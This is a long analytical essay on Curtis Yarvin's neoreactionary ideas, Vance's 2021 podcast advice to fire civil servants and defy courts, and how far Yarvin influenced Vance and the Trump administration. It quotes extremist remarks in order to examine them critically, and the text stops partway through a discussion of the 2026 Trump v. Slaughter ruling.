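# JD Vance, Curtis Yarvin and the debate over neoreaction in the Trump administration

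## Curtis Yarvin's ideas and what Vance said in 2021

JD Vance has been vice president since January 2025. Curtis Yarvin is a computer programmer and blogger who thinks the United States should replace democracy with rule by one person. In September 2021, while running for the Senate in Ohio, Vance mentioned Yarvin on a podcast. In the same part of the conversation, he urged Donald Trump to fire civil servants in a second term and defy any court that objected. Journalists and scholars have since debated how much neoreaction, Yarvin's school of thought, has influenced Vance and the Trump administration. Much of that debate relies on the podcast, but a widely circulated version of Vance's remarks omits the middle.

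Vance came to politics from Silicon Valley, where he worked at Mithril Capital, one of the billionaire Peter Thiel's investment firms. James Pogue reported in *Inside the New Right, Where Peter Thiel Is Placing His Biggest Bets* (2022) that Thiel later put more than $10 million into political groups backing two Senate candidates, Vance and Blake Masters of Arizona. Vance won his race in 2022, and Trump picked him as running mate in July 2024. Pogue also described Vance and Yarvin as friends, though how close they are is disputed.

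### Yarvin's argument

Yarvin graduated from Brown University at eighteen, dropped out of a doctorate at Berkeley and spent years building a computing platform called Urbit. *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?* (Prokop, 2022) traces his political turn to the 2004 election, when he decided that the press was shielding the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, and that conservatives who complained about media bias had missed a much deeper problem. In 2007 he started a blog, Unqualified Reservations, under the name Mencius Moldbug.

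The blog is long, jokey and often deliberately offensive. The New Yorker's *AUTOCRACY NOW!* (2025) puts one 2008 series, an open letter to progressives, at 120,000 words. The ninth part, Unqualified Reservations' *OL9* (2008), promises to explain "how to uninstall a cathedral" and jokes that writer and reader are now plotting to restore the Stuart kings. Neoreaction grew out of this material. It is hard to know how literally to take any given line, but the underlying argument is fairly consistent.

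Yarvin starts from the claim that the president does not run the government, because Congress and the courts constrain him and the agencies' permanent staff outlasts him. He argues that these officials don't set the country's direction either, because they take their ideas of what is true and respectable from the universities and the news media. In his view, those institutions therefore hold the real power, and he calls them, together, the Cathedral.

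Nobody runs the Cathedral in Yarvin's theory, and readers most often go wrong by taking it for a conspiracy. Journalists and academics compete for attention and status, and in his view they win both by attacking whatever threatens the established order, so thousands of people push in the same direction without anyone telling them to. He also borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, as Jamison and Dwoskin explain in *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, their 2025 profile for the Washington Post. On this account, ideas spread when they suit the people who hold them, whether or not they are true, and ideas that give educated people more to manage suit them very well. Yarvin's favourite evidence is that Harvard and Yale always seem to agree. Competition for status could explain that, but so could people at both universities looking at the same facts, and the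 theory offers no obvious way to tell which.

If the diagnosis is right, elections can't fix much. Voters don't choose professors or editors, and an elected president inherits a staff he mostly cannot dismiss, because civil service laws let agencies fire most federal employees only for cause and give those employees a right of appeal. So Yarvin thinks conservatives waste their energy on fights over gay marriage or critical race theory. He would replace the whole arrangement with something like a company, run by one chief executive with complete authority. He admits that "an unaccountable autocracy is a real problem", and Prokop notes that the ruler might answer to some kind of board of directors. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* explains that Yarvin grouped democracy with fascism and communism, rather than seeing it as the opposite of dictatorship, because in all three, coalitions rule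 by seizing power for a time. Democratic coalitions do this by handing out benefits to their supporters.

RAGE, short for "Retire All Government Employees", is the first step. Yarvin was using the acronym by 2012, in a talk about rebooting the government. Wonkette's *Somebody Should Ask JD Vance About The Fascist* quotes one such speech, in which Yarvin calls a government "just a corporation which owns a country" and tells Americans to get over their "dictator phobia". The acronym reached a new audience in 2025, when Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), began pushing federal workers out of their jobs.

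### What Vance said to Jack Murphy

Vance spent about ninety minutes talking with Jack Murphy, who hosted a YouTube talk show and ran a men's group called the Liminal Order. Pogue, who listened to the interview a few weeks later at a conservative conference in Orlando where Vance and Yarvin were both guests, gives the clearest account of the moment when Yarvin's name comes up. Wonkette's write-up of a September 2024 Rachel Maddow broadcast includes Murphy's question. Mother Jones' *J.D. Vance Appeared With Podcaster Who Once Said "Feminists Need Rape"*, from August 2022, has the longest quotation from what followed. None of the three prints the whole exchange, but they overlap enough to be pieced together.

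Vance had been saying that the country needed to rip out its leadership class "like a tumor". Murphy said the institutions were rotten all the way through and asked what anyone could do "besides voting them out", which in his view plainly wasn't working. Vance called this a tough question, and maybe the one that now confronted them. Murphy chuckled when Vance then said, "there's this guy Curtis Yarvin, who has written about some of these things."

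Vance then described an option he did not favour, which was to accept that the whole system was going to "fall in on itself". Conservatives would save what they could and wait for the "inevitable collapse". Pogue reports that Vance thought this pessimistic, though the word is Pogue's paraphrase rather than a direct quotation.

Only then did Vance give his own view, which was that conservatives should "seize the institutions of the left" and use them as weapons against it. His models were Germany after the Nazis and Iraq after Saddam Hussein, where the victors purged the old ruling party from public life. America needed a "de-woke-ification program" on the same lines. (The German comparison may have come a moment earlier, since Mother Jones presents it as the direct reply to Murphy.)

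Vance then turned to the federal government. He said he sympathized with the view that the United States' real constitutional republic had been replaced by an administrative state, in which agencies and their permanent staff act as a power of their own. He said Trump could win an election and still fail to get his people into the important jobs. Vance also sympathized with the desire of many conservatives to "deconstruct" the administrative state, but he offered another option, to "seize the administrative state for our own purposes".

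Vance predicted that Trump would run again in 2024. He said that in a second term Trump should fire "every single mid-level bureaucrat" and "every civil servant" and replace them with "our people". Vance expected lawsuits, and said that when the courts stepped in, Trump should follow Andrew Jackson's example and tell the public, "the chief justice has made his ruling, now let him enforce it."

Later in the interview, Vance compared America to the late Roman republic and said that conservatives would have to get "pretty wild". Murphy replied that the word "extraconstitutional" had been coming up among his friends. Wonkette describes Vance as readily agreeing to extraconstitutional action. In the fuller quotation in Mother Jones, Murphy goes on to talk about a more aggressive stance and more robust behaviour before Vance answers, "That's exactly right." Vance did not object to the word, but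 it is less clear whether he was endorsing it.

### How the name and the advice came together

Short quotations from the podcast are likely to give readers a different impression of the conversation than the full recording does. Jamison and Dwoskin give the sentence about Yarvin, write that Vance "went on to offer" his advice to Trump, and then quote the parts about firing and the courts. A host on Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* links Yarvin to the advice in almost the same words. IAI's profile page, *Curtis Yarvin*, joins his name to the firing advice with an ellipsis inside a single quotation. Prokop had already linked the two in October 2022, but in reverse order, listing the proposals first and then writing that Vance "acknowledged he had an intellectual inspiration".

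"Went on to" gets the sequence right. Vance mentioned Yarvin right beside the collapse option, rejected that option, proposed something else in his own name, and then said those things. He did not credit Yarvin with the plan to fire the civil service, though a reader of the short version will naturally conclude that he did.

WBUR's *JD Vance and the rise of the 'New Right'* (2024) falls in between. The public radio station played a longer clip, in which Vance goes straight from Yarvin's name to the passage about deconstructing the administrative state, without the collapse option. The producers most likely trimmed the middle. WBUR's transcript also has Vance saying "a lot of concerns that said" the administrative state should go, but he almost certainly said "a lot of conservatives have said", since Mother Jones has him attributing the idea to many conservatives. So even in WBUR's version,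 Vance credits the deconstruction idea to conservatives at large and then moves away from it towards seizure.

Mother Jones never mentions Yarvin. Its report covers the purge, the courts and Jackson at greater length than any other, and it refers to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to explain the talk of deconstruction. Someone who read only that report in 2022 would have linked the advice to Bannon rather than to Yarvin, the link a reader of only the Post would have made in 2025.

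The name is still relevant. The nearest thing "some of these things" could refer to is Murphy's question about how to get rid of a governing class that elections had failed to shift, and Vance's first thought in reply was Yarvin. Pogue takes the name to introduce both possibilities, the collapse and the seizure of power, which is grammatically possible. A narrower reading, in which Yarvin stands only for the collapse, is also plausible because Yarvin has often doubted that anyone could remake the government under Washington's constraints. Vance's wording is consistent with both readings, but it does suggest that he knew Yarvin as a writer on replacing the people who run the country and expected Murphy to know him too.

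Jamison and Dwoskin also claim that Vance and Masters both cited Yarvin with specific reference to RAGE. Masters certainly did, as Pogue watched him tell a crowd of Arizona retirees that a friend had an acronym for draining the swamp, then spell it out to cheers. Vance does not use the acronym in any of the passages that Pogue, WBUR, Mother Jones or the Post itself quote from the podcast.

### RAGE beside Vance's advice

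The two plans might still be the same, whoever got the credit. The New Republic's *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* treats them that way, quoting the firing advice and adding that Yarvin calls this RAGE. The plans do resemble each other, but more closely in some parts than in others.

Yarvin and Vance have similar views on which government employees should go. Yarvin would retire all of them, on good pensions so that they don't make trouble. Vance said "mid-level" and then "every civil servant", which, taken literally, covers about two million people. But in the speech Wonkette quotes, Yarvin also includes universities and nonprofit groups in the system to be destroyed. Vance wanted to fight those institutions as well, but his advice to Trump was about federal staff.

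Vance and Yarvin disagree about what should happen once the officials are gone. Vance would keep the agencies and fill them with "our people". Yarvin told Michael Anton, a former Trump official, that a president should not try to take control of the agencies through appointments. Instead, he should cut off their money, so that they "totally cease to exist", and have new bodies ready to take over the work that matters. Yarvin thinks replacing hostile officials with loyal ones is the sort of half-measure that always fails. Vance's plan also has roots in unitary executive theory, a respectable legal view that owes nothing to Yarvin. It holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, including the power to remove its officials.

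Yarvin and Vance also differ on elections. Yarvin's ruler would win an election after openly promising to take absolute power, then fill Congress with followers chosen for their obedience so that nobody could impeach him. After that, voting would decide very little. Vance assumed in his advice that Trump would win in 2024, and he did not mention ending elections afterwards. His complaint was nearly the opposite of Yarvin's, since he was angry that winning an election didn't bring control of the government. There is reason to doubt how committed he was to elections, because he let Murphy's remark about voting pass without protest, but he did not propose abolishing democracy.

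Yarvin and Vance come closest on the courts. Yarvin has suggested that a new president treat Supreme Court rulings as advice and declare that *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established the courts' power to strike down laws, was wrongly decided. Vance had a single confrontation in mind, over the firings, but a president who can ignore the Court once when it matters most has gone a long way towards Yarvin's position. Unitary executive theory does not support Vance here, because it concerns who controls the executive branch and gives the president no right to disobey judges.

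These comparisons all use Yarvin's full programme, which Prokop assembled in October 2022 from posts and podcasts of various dates. RAGE was much less developed when Yarvin first proposed it. Similarities between Vance's remarks and the full programme therefore can't show what Vance had read by September 2021.

### The Andrew Jackson line

Vance's last piece of advice refers to *Worcester v. Georgia*. Georgia had extended its laws over Cherokee land, and its courts convicted a missionary, Samuel Worcester, of living there without a state licence. In March 1832 the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and reversed the conviction. Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until the governor pardoned him the following January.

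Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee gone from the state, did nothing to help. But he had no order to disobey, because the Court had addressed its order to a Georgia court and adjourned for the year before it could respond to Georgia's defiance. Mother Jones describes him as refusing to accept the decision, which is how most people remember it.

He probably never spoke the line either. The earliest known source is Horace Greeley's history *The American Conflict*, published in 1864, nearly two decades after Jackson's death, and Greeley relied on a former congressman's recollection. Most historians doubt the attribution. Jackson did express a similar sentiment in a letter in April 1832, writing that the decision had "fell still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia yield. But he was describing a court too weak to force a state to comply, while Vance was recommending that a president defy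 a ruling against himself. Jackson's position is not much of a precedent for that.

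## Did Yarvin influence Vance? The reporters' case and the rebuttals

Vance plainly knew who Yarvin was in 2021, but it is much harder to establish whether Yarvin ever changed Vance's mind about anything. Gil Duran, a freelance journalist who covers technology and politics, made the boldest claim of influence in The New Republic in July 2024, just after Vance joined Trump's ticket. Duran wrote that Vance and Thiel shared a radical ideology whose goal was to destroy government as Americans know it, and that they got it "at least in part, from Yarvin".

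Much of Duran's argument is about Vance's past associations. As a Yale law student in 2011, Vance heard Thiel give a talk, emailed him afterwards and eventually went to work for him in San Francisco. Thiel and the technology investor Marc Andreessen later put money into Vance's fund, Narya Capital. Yarvin moved in the same circle, and the Thiel biographer Max Chafkin calls him its "house political philosopher". Duran thinks Vance must have picked up his extremism in San Francisco, because it could not have come from his Appalachian childhood or from Yale. These connections gave Vance the opportunity to absorb Yarvin's ideas, but plenty of conservatives who never worked for Thiel also wanted to purge the civil service.

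Del Valle (2024) went nearly as far as Duran, suggesting in *JD Vance thinks monarchists have some good ideas* that perhaps nobody online had shaped Vance's thinking more than Yarvin. But Del Valle also named other influences, and thought Vance had not adopted Yarvin's more extreme ideas and probably wouldn't.

The best evidence for the reporters' case is still that Vance brought up Yarvin himself. Most Senate candidates would have little to gain from mentioning a monarchist blogger, though it may have helped with Murphy's audience. Pogue writes that Vance "openly cites" Yarvin as a political influence, but the citation he quotes is from the podcast. Prokop and Del Valle rely on the same sentence, which doesn't say that Yarvin persuaded Vance of anything.

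### How well they know each other

Yarvin told Jamison and Dwoskin that he met Vance and Blake Masters at social gatherings when both men worked for Thiel, before either went into politics. So Vance had already met Yarvin when he named him to Murphy.

Pogue saw Vance and Yarvin together a few weeks after the podcast, at the Orlando conference. One evening Yarvin and his girlfriend left a conversation with Pogue because Vance and a small group were expecting them at a private, "slightly hush-hush" dinner. Pogue wasn't there and doesn't report what anyone discussed. The morning after Vance's keynote speech, Pogue, who was hungover, found Vance and Yarvin waiting for their cars at the hotel entrance. Yarvin asked Pogue and Vance how they felt, and Vance said he felt horrible.

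In a July 2024 Substack post quoted by Del Valle, Yarvin described the relationship very differently, calling Vance a "random normie politician whom I've barely even met". He said he admired Vance but considered him "hardly a 'friend'" and couldn't imagine having influenced him. The Independent also reported the post and noted that Yarvin had kept his distance from the administration's major figures.

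Yarvin's claim that they had "barely even met" is hard to reconcile with a small private dinner and several earlier parties. It isn't entirely false, since a few evenings over several years don't make a close friendship. But Yarvin had an obvious reason to play down the connection, because Trump had just picked Vance and reporters were digging up the podcast.

There is some direct evidence that Yarvin thinks this way. In January 2025, David Marchese of the New York Times suggested to him that people probably overstated his friendship with Vance, and Yarvin replied that it was "definitely overstated". Kofman (2025), in *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin*, the Spanish edition of her New Yorker profile, writes that she had lunch with Yarvin the day the interview came out. He was relieved at how it had gone and told her his main aim had been to avoid damaging any of his relationships.

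Later that month Yarvin told Ian Ward of Politico that he had spoken to Vance once since the election, when they ran into each other at a party. The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'* reproduces the exchange. By Yarvin's account, Vance greeted him with "Yarvin, you reactionary fascist", and Yarvin thanked the vice president and said he was glad he hadn't stopped Vance from getting elected. Yarvin didn't think Vance meant the greeting in a bad way or a good way.

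Yarvin is the only source for this story. If it is accurate, the exchange sounds like teasing, and Vance would be unlikely to tease a man he had barely met. The reply also suggests that Yarvin had seen himself as a liability to the campaign. But one chance conversation in almost three months is little contact for a supposed mentor.

Neither Yarvin's denials nor his boasts, then, are fully reliable. In private emails that BuzzFeed News later published, he claimed to have been "coaching Thiel". Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard who debated Yarvin in 2025, told Jamison and Dwoskin that she wasn't sure he was "a reliable witness to his own views". Vance's own account would be better evidence. *Shall we get ahead of the cycle with the next JD Vance* (2024) quotes a July 2024 passage in which Ward wrote that Vance "has said he considers Yarvin a friend". Ward was paraphrasing,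 so it is hard to tell how warmly Vance put it.

Vance's staff did not respond when WBUR asked for an interview with him in July 2024 for its programme on the New Right, and the White House declined to comment for the Post's profile of Yarvin in May 2025. Neither is much evidence either way, since politicians routinely avoid questions like these whether or not the answer would embarrass them.

### Shared phrases and other teachers

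Duran and others also point to how alike Vance and Yarvin sound, since friends can disagree about politics. WBUR played clips of the two men almost back to back. Yarvin compared the Cathedral to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, and Vance said in 2021 that universities "control what we call truth and what we call falsity". Both men compared America to the late Roman republic. Vance also talked about "redpilling", which means seeing through official beliefs. The term comes from the film *The Matrix*, and Yarvin brought it into right-wing politics.

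The remark about universities is the closest match, because it contains the central idea of the Cathedral. The other parallels are weaker. Pogue calls the comparison with Rome a common view on the New Right, and by 2021 "red pill" had long been ordinary slang for supporting Trump.

De-Baathification, the Iraqi purge that Vance cited as a model, is even weaker evidence of Yarvin's influence. In The New Republic, Duran used it to show that Vance and Yarvin both favored purges. About a week later, he said on WBUR that Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, had also compared purging Democrats from government to de-Baathification and denazification. Vance could have picked up the comparison from Srinivasan, from Yarvin, or from the Iraq war, in which he served as a Marine. Phrases like these show which circles he moved in but not who he learned from.

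Many of the underlying ideas are also much older than Yarvin's blog. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* traces the Cathedral to James Burnham, a former Marxist and editor at the conservative magazine National Review, whom Yarvin cites openly. Burnham treated political ideals mainly as tools that elites use to justify their rule, and his followers have argued since the 1980s that liberalism serves to justify bureaucracy. In its earliest days, National Review ran a column called "The Liberal Line", which joked that liberals took their opinions from a party headquarters, as Communists did. Del Valle points out that Trump had signed an order in October 2020 stripping job protections from some federal posts. Vance gave his advice about firing civil servants eleven months later, so he may have been urging Trump to go further with Trump's own policy.

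Vance had other influences as well. *The mind of J.D. Vance* (Fea, 2024) sets out a list, published by Ward in July 2024, of seven people and groups that had shaped him. Yarvin is on it, along with Thiel, the political theorist Patrick Deneen, the French philosopher René Girard, the writers Sohrab Ahmari and Rod Dreher, and the circle around the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. *The Seven Thinkers and Groups That Have Shaped JD Vance's Unusual World* (AllSides, 2024) quotes Ward's introduction, which credits Vance's relationships with such writers with helping to turn him from a critic of Trump into a loyalist. In the conservative press, *JD Vance has some weird influences* (The Spectator Australia, 2024) suggested that Vance might be the first vice president to draw ideas from the "extremely online" New Right.

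Deneen and Ahmari are postliberals, a mostly Catholic group who believe that liberalism's emphasis on individual freedom has worn away family, faith and community, and that government should promote a shared idea of the good. Vance has spoken much more openly about them than about Yarvin. MPR News (2024) reports that he told speakers at a 2022 postliberal conference in Ohio that he had admired many of them "from afar", and that he has met leading postliberals privately. Hart reports in *Peak Postliberalism* that Vance described himself as a member of "the postliberal right" at a May 2023 event for Deneen's book *Regime Change*.

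Those events came after the podcast, so, like Vance's later meetings with Yarvin, they can't prove where his 2021 views came from. But his religious turn came earlier. Dreher, a traditionalist Christian writer, attended Vance's baptism as a Catholic in 2019, and Vance discussed his conversion at some length in the same interview with Murphy.

Part of Vance's advice also fits postliberalism better than it fits Yarvin's ideas. Postliberals want to use the state and need people to run it, and Vance wanted to seize the agencies rather than abolish them. He has praised the way Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, brought universities under government control. In his foreword to a book by Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, Vance called for "an offensive conservatism" that would block the left and also rebuild. But Yarvin's ideal king would call a truce in the culture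 war. The Bulwark describes the result as authoritarian rule with socially moderate features, which has little to offer a Catholic postliberal.

Girard's theory explains less of this, and has more to do with Vance's conversion than with the civil service. Girard argued that people learn what to want by copying one another, that the copying makes them rivals, and that communities relieve the tension by turning on a scapegoat. Vance came to his work through Thiel, who had known Girard at Stanford, which does show that time in Thiel's circle could lead to quite different reading.

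None of these sources accounts well for the advice to defy the courts, the point on which Vance and Yarvin were closest. The Bulwark quotes Yarvin as writing that the courts "may have any opinion they like" and that a president answers only to voters, but that passage dates from 2022, after Vance gave the advice. Yarvin could have said similar things to Vance earlier, but there is no record of it, and Vance could have found the Jackson story in many popular histories.

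Vance's friends on the right tend to tell his story in religious terms. In the profile that the Anchorage Daily News (2022) carried, Dreher defended Vance's conversion to Trump by saying Trump had stayed the same while "the Left went berserk". After Ward's article came out, Dreher wrote that he was not surprised to be "in J.D.'s head with my pal Patrick Deneen". In *JD Agonistes*, Hanson (2026) notes that Bishop Robert Barron found a "fundamentally Augustinian arc" in Vance's 2026 memoir, *Communion*. These remarks offer another account of how Vance got his views, but they don't answer the claim about Yarvin.

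### What the DOGE advisers said

The reporters have better evidence about government staff than about Vance. For their May 2025 profile, Jamison and Dwoskin spoke to two people who had advised DOGE, both anonymously. One said Yarvin had offered "the most crisp articulation" of what DOGE was trying to achieve, and added, "You want to lessen the power of the cathedral." The Post also quotes one of the two as saying, "It's an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin." This person said they had used "the Curtis theory" to empower people on the ground, "even if they can't admit it publicly".

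Both advisers said that Yarvin wasn't directly advising DOGE, but that his writing had encouraged some of Musk's lieutenants to see budget cuts as part of a grander ideological project.

The word "everyone" is surely an exaggeration, and it isn't clear whether the adviser meant policymakers at DOGE or across the administration, but the basic claim is believable. Andrew Kloster, then the new general counsel of the federal personnel office, had used Yarvin's own vocabulary to explain the work, saying that replacing civil servants could help Trump defeat the Cathedral. Kofman also found readers elsewhere in government, including a State Department official who had followed Yarvin since his Moldbug days and told her that Yarvin channelled the spirit of the times. Yarvin gave Marchese a similar account, saying that his ideas circulate "mostly through the staffers who swim in this very online soup".

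The advisers mention Vance only once in their published remarks. One of them said that Andreessen, Musk, Trump, "JD" and the investor David Sacks had not sat round a dinner table at Mar-a-Lago and decided to put Yarvin's ideas into practice. "It's more like, Yarvin is the brain," the adviser said. Jamison and Dwoskin list Vance among Yarvin's better-known readers, but they don't quote either adviser as saying that Vance passed the ideas on or used them to steer DOGE. Allen said there was "no question" that Yarvin's work offered a blueprint, but she was referring to DOGE, which was Musk's project, rather than to Vance. Yarvin says he has never met Musk.

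### Justification more than direction

Several writers who dislike Yarvin think reporters have made too much of him. In a January 2025 newsletter, the journalist Max Read compared him to a much-hyped baseball prospect who still can't make the opening-day roster. Read accepted that Yarvin had some influence and that Vance had cited him approvingly, but argued that most coverage gets the direction of influence backwards, because Thiel already wanted power and Yarvin gave him an intellectual excuse for it. He added that almost anything Trump or Musk does could come from greed, convenience or any of several right-wing traditions, so a resemblance to Yarvin's ideas proves very little.

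The Bulwark gives Yarvin more credit, while doubting that he has "real, specific influence" on the administration. It argues that he created a "permission structure", a set of justifications that lets people change their views and behaviour. An investor who believes universities and newspapers are a self-serving priesthood can stop listening to them. Someone who believes most of the government shouldn't exist can see indiscriminate cuts as principled, and someone who believes monarchy is better than bureaucracy can tolerate a president who ignores limits. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism, made a similar argument to the Post about DOGE. He thought it would probably have existed anyway, but that Yarvin bears some responsibility because he had spent a good deal of time "creating a justifying framework for it".

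This is more persuasive than the idea of Yarvin as a hidden mastermind, but it doesn't make him harmless. If someone acts only after finding a good excuse, the excuse has influenced them. That could well describe Andreessen, who was a political moderate for years before he became a Trump donor. It is less convincing for Vance, who was running in a Republican primary in 2021, wanted Trump's endorsement and had good reason to sound radical. He had little need for Yarvin's ideas to justify attacking bureaucrats, though he may have found them useful for making the attack sound thought through.

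Kofman's position is less one-sided than her profile suggests. In the profile, she ranks Yarvin among the most influential illiberal thinkers in the country. On The New Yorker's podcast about the profile, *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), she said that his influence on the right "maybe can't be overstated", but added that he gets many of his ideas from conversations with powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. If so, Vance and Yarvin may have picked up some of their shared ideas from the same social circles.

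Ward and Duran had already argued about this on WBUR in July 2024. Duran called Vance "largely the creation of Peter Thiel", and said that when a politician spends ten years beside a billionaire, the billionaire is pretty much the boss. Ward thought this too narrow. He agreed Vance owed Thiel a great deal politically, but said the thinkers Vance mentions mostly offer abstract theory rather than policies, and often contradict one another. In his view, Vance names them partly to show a small, bookish group of conservatives that he belongs with them. Ward wasn't sure how much policy Vance took from Thiel, Yarvin or anyone else.

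Duran replied that the plan was Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for a second Trump term, and that the various factions were converging on it. In early 2025, as Musk's team moved through the agencies, he reprinted the exchange in his newsletter, The Nerd Reich, and invited readers to decide who had been right. Duran was right to expect an aggressive attack on the civil service. But his example weakens the claim about Yarvin, because Heritage is an old conservative institution with its own reasons for wanting to control the bureaucracy.

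Ward's point about signalling is close to a harsher explanation, that Vance says whatever his current audience wants to hear. Quillette (2024) quotes David Frum, a former mentor of Vance's, who thinks the early Vance was designed to please one set of patrons and the later one was aimed at "the Thiel-Trump-Tucker nexus". (Tucker is the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.) On that view, the mention of Yarvin is better evidence of what Murphy's listeners wanted to hear than of what Vance believes. Hanson thinks even "opportunist" is the wrong word, because it assumes there is a real Vance beneath the performance, and he sees a man who keeps reinventing himself. The Anchorage Daily News profile argues the opposite, that Vance's new politics express an alienation he had felt all along. Yarvin plays a fairly small part in all three accounts.

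### The Hitler posts of October 2026

The argument resumed in October 2026, when Yarvin wrote on X that whenever he was in Britain, people asked him, "what would Hitler do?" He added, "As if it was that easy", and said Hitler "wouldn't even know where to start". Raw Story's *JD Vance catches heat after his favorite pseudointellectual praises Hitler again* (2026) took this to mean that Britain needed a Hitler-like leader to deal with immigration. The post is more ambiguous than that, as Yarvin's usually are, but it doesn't reject the question. The previous December, he had written that Hitler "was a genius", though not an infallible one. Days after the post about Britain, Yarvin, who comes from a secular Jewish family, wondered on X whether AI might "solve the Jewish problem".

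Critics directed much of their anger at Vance. Tom Joscelyn, a counterterrorism expert, called Yarvin "a major influence" on the vice president. Will Stancil, a progressive activist, asked whether Yarvin wasn't Vance's favourite public intellectual, and said Vance openly endorses the views of a man who openly endorses Hitler. Stancil's claim goes well beyond anything Vance said on the podcast. The posts are a good reason to ask Vance what he thinks of Yarvin now, but they can't show what he took from Yarvin five years earlier.

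Duran (2026), in *Antichrist, Hitler and JD Vance's 2028 problem*, complained that hardly anyone in the mainstream press was asking about this, whereas Democrats have to answer for the left-wing podcaster Hasan Piker. He predicted that Vance's luck wouldn't last through a presidential campaign. Duran also quoted Thiel, who had recently told an interviewer in Berlin that he was "always hesitant to overrate" his own part in Vance's rise. Thiel acknowledged encouraging Vance's first book and helping to fund his Senate race, but Duran still says that Thiel essentially created Vance.

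In November, Zack Beauchamp argued in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (2026) that Yarvin's work contains very little that could influence anyone. He went through two recent pieces, including one on the midterms in which Yarvin claims that American parties are "armies" and an election is a war. Beauchamp points out that all elections are contests for power, and that Yarvin never explains what makes American ones more warlike or gives evidence that a Democratic win in 2028 would lead to a one-party state. This is a fair criticism of the new essays, but it works less well against RAGE, which is crude yet clear.

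Beauchamp nevertheless states as fact that Yarvin became an influence on Vance, linking to Prokop's October 2022 article as support. Duran's October piece links to his own 2024 New Republic article. Both linked articles rely heavily on what Vance told Jack Murphy in September 2021.

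## Firing civil servants and defying courts: Vance's later statements and the government's record

When interviewers asked Vance about his 2021 advice in 2024, he scaled down the part about firing people without retracting it, and he defended the part about the courts. As vice president he has been more careful, and his best-known attacks on judges stop short of telling Trump to disobey them. The administration has fired many federal workers, mostly with the Supreme Court's permission.

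### What Vance has said since

George Stephanopoulos raised the podcast with Vance on ABC's *This Week* on 4 February 2024 (ABC News, *E. Jean Carroll ruling is about getting Trump ‘off the ballot’*, 2024). He summed up Vance's advice as firing everyone in the government and then defying the Supreme Court. Vance objected that he had meant only mid-level bureaucrats, and Stephanopoulos reminded him that he had also said "every civil servant in the administrative state".

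According to Fox News's report of the exchange, Vance complained that officials don't respond to the elected branches. He cited the Defense Department, where he said staff had fought Trump's 2019 decision to move troops out of Syria and Jordan. He argued that people who won't follow the rules have to go. That is a fairly modest position, since the law already lets agencies fire employees who refuse legitimate instructions.

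On the courts, Vance switched to a hypothetical about the army. He said that if the Supreme Court ruled that a president couldn't fire a general, "that would be an illegitimate ruling" and the president "would have to respond to it". He added that earlier presidents had done so. Stephanopoulos told Vance he had made it very clear that he thought a president could defy the Court. Vance began to answer, "No, no, George", but the programme muted his microphone and went to a break.

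A general is a convenient example because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but Vance's advice on the podcast had been about civil servants.

Vance did not mention the general when he talked to Ian Ward for a Politico Magazine profile published in March 2024. Asked about the 2021 advice, he answered "Yup", according to AlterNet's *'Yup': JD Vance exposed as key architect of effort to 'entirely upend'*. (AlterNet dates the interview to 2023, but Democracy Now! said in July 2024 that Ward had interviewed Vance over several months earlier that year.) Reason's *Presidents Should Not Ignore Court Rulings* (2025) reprints his longer reply, in which he called the issue "a democracy thing" and said the bureaucracy had to answer to elected officials. He said that if the Supreme Court told an elected president he couldn't control his own staff, the constitutional crisis would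 be that ruling, "not whatever Trump or whoever else does in response."

This is his clearest statement on the subject, and it repeats the 2021 advice with an argument attached.

Vance returned to the subject as vice president in February 2025. A federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, had just ordered the administration to keep DOGE out of the Treasury's payment systems. Vance wrote on X that it would be illegal for a judge to tell a general how to run a military operation or tell the attorney general how to use her discretion as a prosecutor. He concluded that "judges aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power."

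Almost nobody would dispute that sentence, because it is limited to what is "legitimate", which the lawsuits were meant to decide. The Bend Bulletin's *J.D. Vance is playing a dangerous legal game* (2025) points out that both of his examples have limits. If Congress banned a war against Canada and the president fought it anyway, a court could plausibly order the generals to stop. A court could certainly stop an attorney general from selling prosecutions for bribes. The commentary grants that Vance did not directly call for the administration to defy a court order.

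Three months later, Vance gave an interview in Rome to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, published as *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. By then the dispute was over deportations rather than staff. Vance accused the courts of trying to "quite literally overturn the will of the American people", though he added that he didn't mean most courts. He also criticised Chief Justice John Roberts for saying that the judiciary's role was to check the excesses of the executive. Vance called this "a profoundly wrong sentiment", arguing that judges also had to check their own branch.

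But Vance said the administration would keep working through the immigration courts and the Supreme Court "as much as possible". He defended Trump's idea of sending American criminals to prisons in El Salvador by saying Trump had promised to follow the courts. These statements are much more deferential to the courts than the Jackson line, though "as much as possible" leaves some room for exceptions.

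An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes excerpts from *Regime Change*, a book by the reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan. The excerpts portray Vance and Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, urging Trump to use the Insurrection Act to send troops against protesters. If the account is right, Vance wanted to go further than Trump did. It is little evidence of his views on defying courts, though, because Congress passed the Act and a president can invoke it without disobeying a court.

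### The argument, step by step

Vance's argument, spelled out, is that the president may remove people who work in the executive branch, that a court ruling denying this is illegitimate, and that a president may ignore an illegitimate ruling. Each claim depends on the one before it, but someone can accept one and reject the next.

Unitary executive theory helps Vance with the claim about removal, which is much stronger now than it was in 2021. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) held that Congress could not stop the president from firing a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Court drew on Alexander Hamilton's view that executive officers should be the president's assistants and work under his supervision. It reasoned that if they are, the president must be able to remove them at will.

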